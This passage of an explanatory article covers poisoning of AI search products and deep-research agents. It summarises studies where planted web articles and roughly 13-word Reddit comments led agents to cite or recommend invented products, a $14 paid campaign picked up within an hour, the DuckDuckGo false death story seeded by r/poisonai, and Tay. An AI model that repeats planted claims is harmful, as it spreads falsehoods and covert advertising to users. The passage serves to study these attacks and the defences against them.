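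After an approximate reversal, the repaired model would have to behave like the control. For the bridge, both models should give 1962 by a similar margin, whether the question uses the wording of the edit, a paraphrase or another language. They should also give the same answers when asked which of two bridges is older and what opened in 1926. The repaired model should retain the later true edits and be able to use them. As with a backdoor, the developer would need to repeat these tests after the next few updates.

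## Reports from deployed systems

Public reports about poisoned products usually consist of a saved wrong answer, a link to the text behind it and a comment from the company. They rarely include anything like a matched control. This evidence is enough to show that planted text reached users, but it usually does not show when the wrong answers stopped, or whether the text came through the model's weights or from a web page the product looked up at the time.

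Timing sometimes shows whether an assistant learned a false claim in training or retrieved it from the web. Training and releasing a model takes weeks or months, so if a claim appears in an assistant's answers a day after someone posted it, the assistant almost certainly retrieved it. A link to the page in the answer also suggests retrieval. The most direct test is to ask the same model with web search switched off. If it still gives the false answer, it probably learned the claim in training.

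### What deletion removes from a retrieval system

A retrieval system can recover from a poisoned entry without training. Suppose a search engine indexes the bridge article at 12:20, while the article gives 1926, and indexes it again at 18:00 the next day. An assistant that relies on this index could give the wrong year for almost 30 hours, although an editor repaired the article after five minutes. Once the index has the repaired article, new answers should give 1962.

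But the index may not hold the only copy. A cached page, a saved summary or an answer stored for reuse would still contain the 1926 date until the product refreshed that copy too. An assistant that keeps notes on a user's earlier conversations could repeat the date months later, and those notes may never be refreshed.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the effect of deleting published articles on live AI search products. They published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing topic. They then asked ten products, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, the same questions every day for 15 days. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in the products' answers before, so the researchers could recognise their own text. They deleted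 all the articles after the measurements on day 11.

Citations fell after the deletion but did not stop. Citations of the opinion articles had stopped by day 12, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on days 12–15, and several other products did so occasionally. Citations of the invented product shifted from Qwen to Yuanbao and Doubao after the deletion, so a deleted page may gain citations in one product while losing them in another. Liu and colleagues suggest cached pages and slow index updates as explanations.

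Some citations were still appearing when the test ended, four days after the deletion. The researchers left no comparison articles online, so part of the fall in citations might have happened without the deletion. The results after deletion are counts of citations, which may overstate how often users still saw the planted claims, because a product can cite a page without repeating its claims. In the first week, once a product had begun citing the articles about the invented product, 36.4% of its answers cited them on average, but only 4.7% contained one of the distinctive phrases or numbers.

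Planted text can also reach an assistant quickly. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to publicise an invented research technique. The service published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated some of the planted details. About a third of the vandalism that editors revert on the English Wikipedia lasts longer than an hour, so an assistant whose index updates that quickly could pick up much of it before editors remove it.

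### Short comments planted for research agents

Deep-research agents run many web searches for one question and combine the results into a report with sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that differently worded questions on a topic often led these agents to the same few pages that anyone can add to, many of them on Reddit. A comment on one of these pages could therefore influence answers to many questions.

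Researchers at Cornell Tech ran three open-source agents on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a service. They used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the snippet for one frequently retrieved page, so they posted nothing online.

| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the planted text | Runs in which the report named the invented product | Share of reports naming it when the search returned the text |
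|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The abstract's figure of 38–51% of generated reports matches the last column, which excludes runs in which the agent never received the planted text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the figure was 18–31%.

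Reports included the product only in runs where the search had returned the planted text. This is consistent with the text affecting only the current run and not changing the model's weights. If so, deleting the comment and refreshing the index should fully protect later reports. It would be too late for a run already in progress, because the agents store what they find in a local knowledge base. In Co-STORM, citing the planted text at a single step was enough to keep it in the knowledge base and carry it into the final report. Finished reports would also still contain the false recommendation.

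These conclusions about deletion are inferences. The researchers posted nothing, so they could not test whether answers changed after a comment was removed, and they did not measure how long moderators would leave such a comment up. For commercial agents, they checked only which sources the reports cited. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. 404 Media wrote in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that 13 words are often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, a stronger claim than the experiments support.

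Filtering would be a poor substitute for deletion. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for odd-looking text would have removed the wrong passages. Blocking eight sites with user-written content kept the planted text out, but it also removed about a fifth of Co-STORM's sources. An automatic quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources.

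Much of the work falls to moderators. After an early draft of the paper became public, a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that it was already a target and changed its moderation. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, and Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### The false rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely reported to users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) links the answer to r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026) describes WKNA News as a site posing as a local news outlet,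 but *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, from Tom's Guide, calls it an official news channel.

Reports differ on how a false story about Trump's death got into an answer from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written incident record, appears to attribute the error to poisoned training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes DuckDuckGo's language model as having absorbed the story. Live retrieval is much more likely, because the answer linked to its sources and, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web and writes a short answer from the pages it finds.

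The age of the models is further evidence that the answer did not come from training. Spider's Web reports that DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI rather than developing its own. These include Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025. The subreddit r/poisonai began in January 2026, and the story gave 7 June 2026 as the date of Trump's death, so these two models cannot have learned the story in training, although nobody has established which model wrote the answer.

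DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and planned further updates. Reddit did not remove the posts, and a Reddit spokesperson told AdNews in August that the company had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content was clearly satire. The false text therefore stayed at the source after the product was corrected, the reverse of the bridge example.

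The evidence that the fix worked is informal. Tom's Guide reported that the tool no longer presented the story as true, and AdNews reported that the error appeared to have been corrected. Neither report describes repeated tests with different wordings or on later dates. A fix to one product also does not protect others, and similar false claims appeared in answers from the search engine Brave.

The posts could still affect the weights of a future model. According to Spider's Web, Reddit has an agreement that allows OpenAI to train on its content, and DuckDuckGo's correction does not affect training data elsewhere. It is not known whether such posts would survive filtering, or have any effect if they did. By then, news reports calling the deaths false would also be available for training. Some members of r/poisonai had mockingly complained that chatbots still correctly described Vance as alive,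 so the campaign that succeeded on DuckDuckGo was failing on some other systems.

### Tay

People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as a case of data poisoning. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its replies to each person. Within hours it was posting offensive messages. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). In an earlier statement, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

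This does not establish that users changed Tay's weights. eWeek describes Tay as first parroting such language and later generating its own. A chatbot can repeat a message without learning anything. The later messages might have come from new training, stored conversations or weaknesses present at launch, and abuse of Tay's "commenting skills" could refer to any of these.

If stored conversations were the only cause of Tay's harmful answers, deleting them would have been enough, but changed weights would have required retraining or restoring an earlier copy of the model. Microsoft took Tay offline, which stopped the harm but did not show which repair would have worked. After that, outsiders could no longer test Tay's answers.

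### Why nobody has traced a reverted entry into a production model

None of these studies and reports traces the effect of a reverted entry on the weights of a production model. The company statements they quote concern an abused chatbot, a corrected search answer and a moderation policy, and none explains how a developer corrected a poisoned update. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unauthorised edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated, but almost all were tests in sandbox areas and none appeared on pages visible to general readers.

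A documented case would be hard to obtain even if such errors were common. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training text, so an outsider cannot check whether it contains the false version of the bridge article. If the model answers 1926 with web search switched off, it may have learned the date from another site or guessed wrong. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their subjects and checking beforehand that the products knew nothing about them. Researchers cannot use this method to trace a vandal's change to a real date.

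The delay makes the connection even harder to notice. Months may pass between the revert and the public release of a model trained on the snapshot, and by then nobody has a particular reason to ask the model about that bridge.

Attributing a later correction would be just as hard. If the next model version answers 1962, the developer may have trained it on the repaired article, changed its post-training, added a filter or connected it to a search engine. The answer may also vary between attempts. An outsider would need to test both versions repeatedly without retrieval, and a developer would also need a matched control.

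Models with public training data offer a better chance. A researcher could identify reverted versions in Wikipedia's edit history, as Joubert did for the French edition, search for them in an open dataset such as Dolma 3, and prompt the models trained on it. Long-lived hoaxes would be the most promising place to start. Zhang and colleagues mention one on the Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022. Those articles would have been in many successive snapshots. The researcher would have to allow for news coverage of the hoax, which could have taught later models that the articles were false even if the training data still included them.
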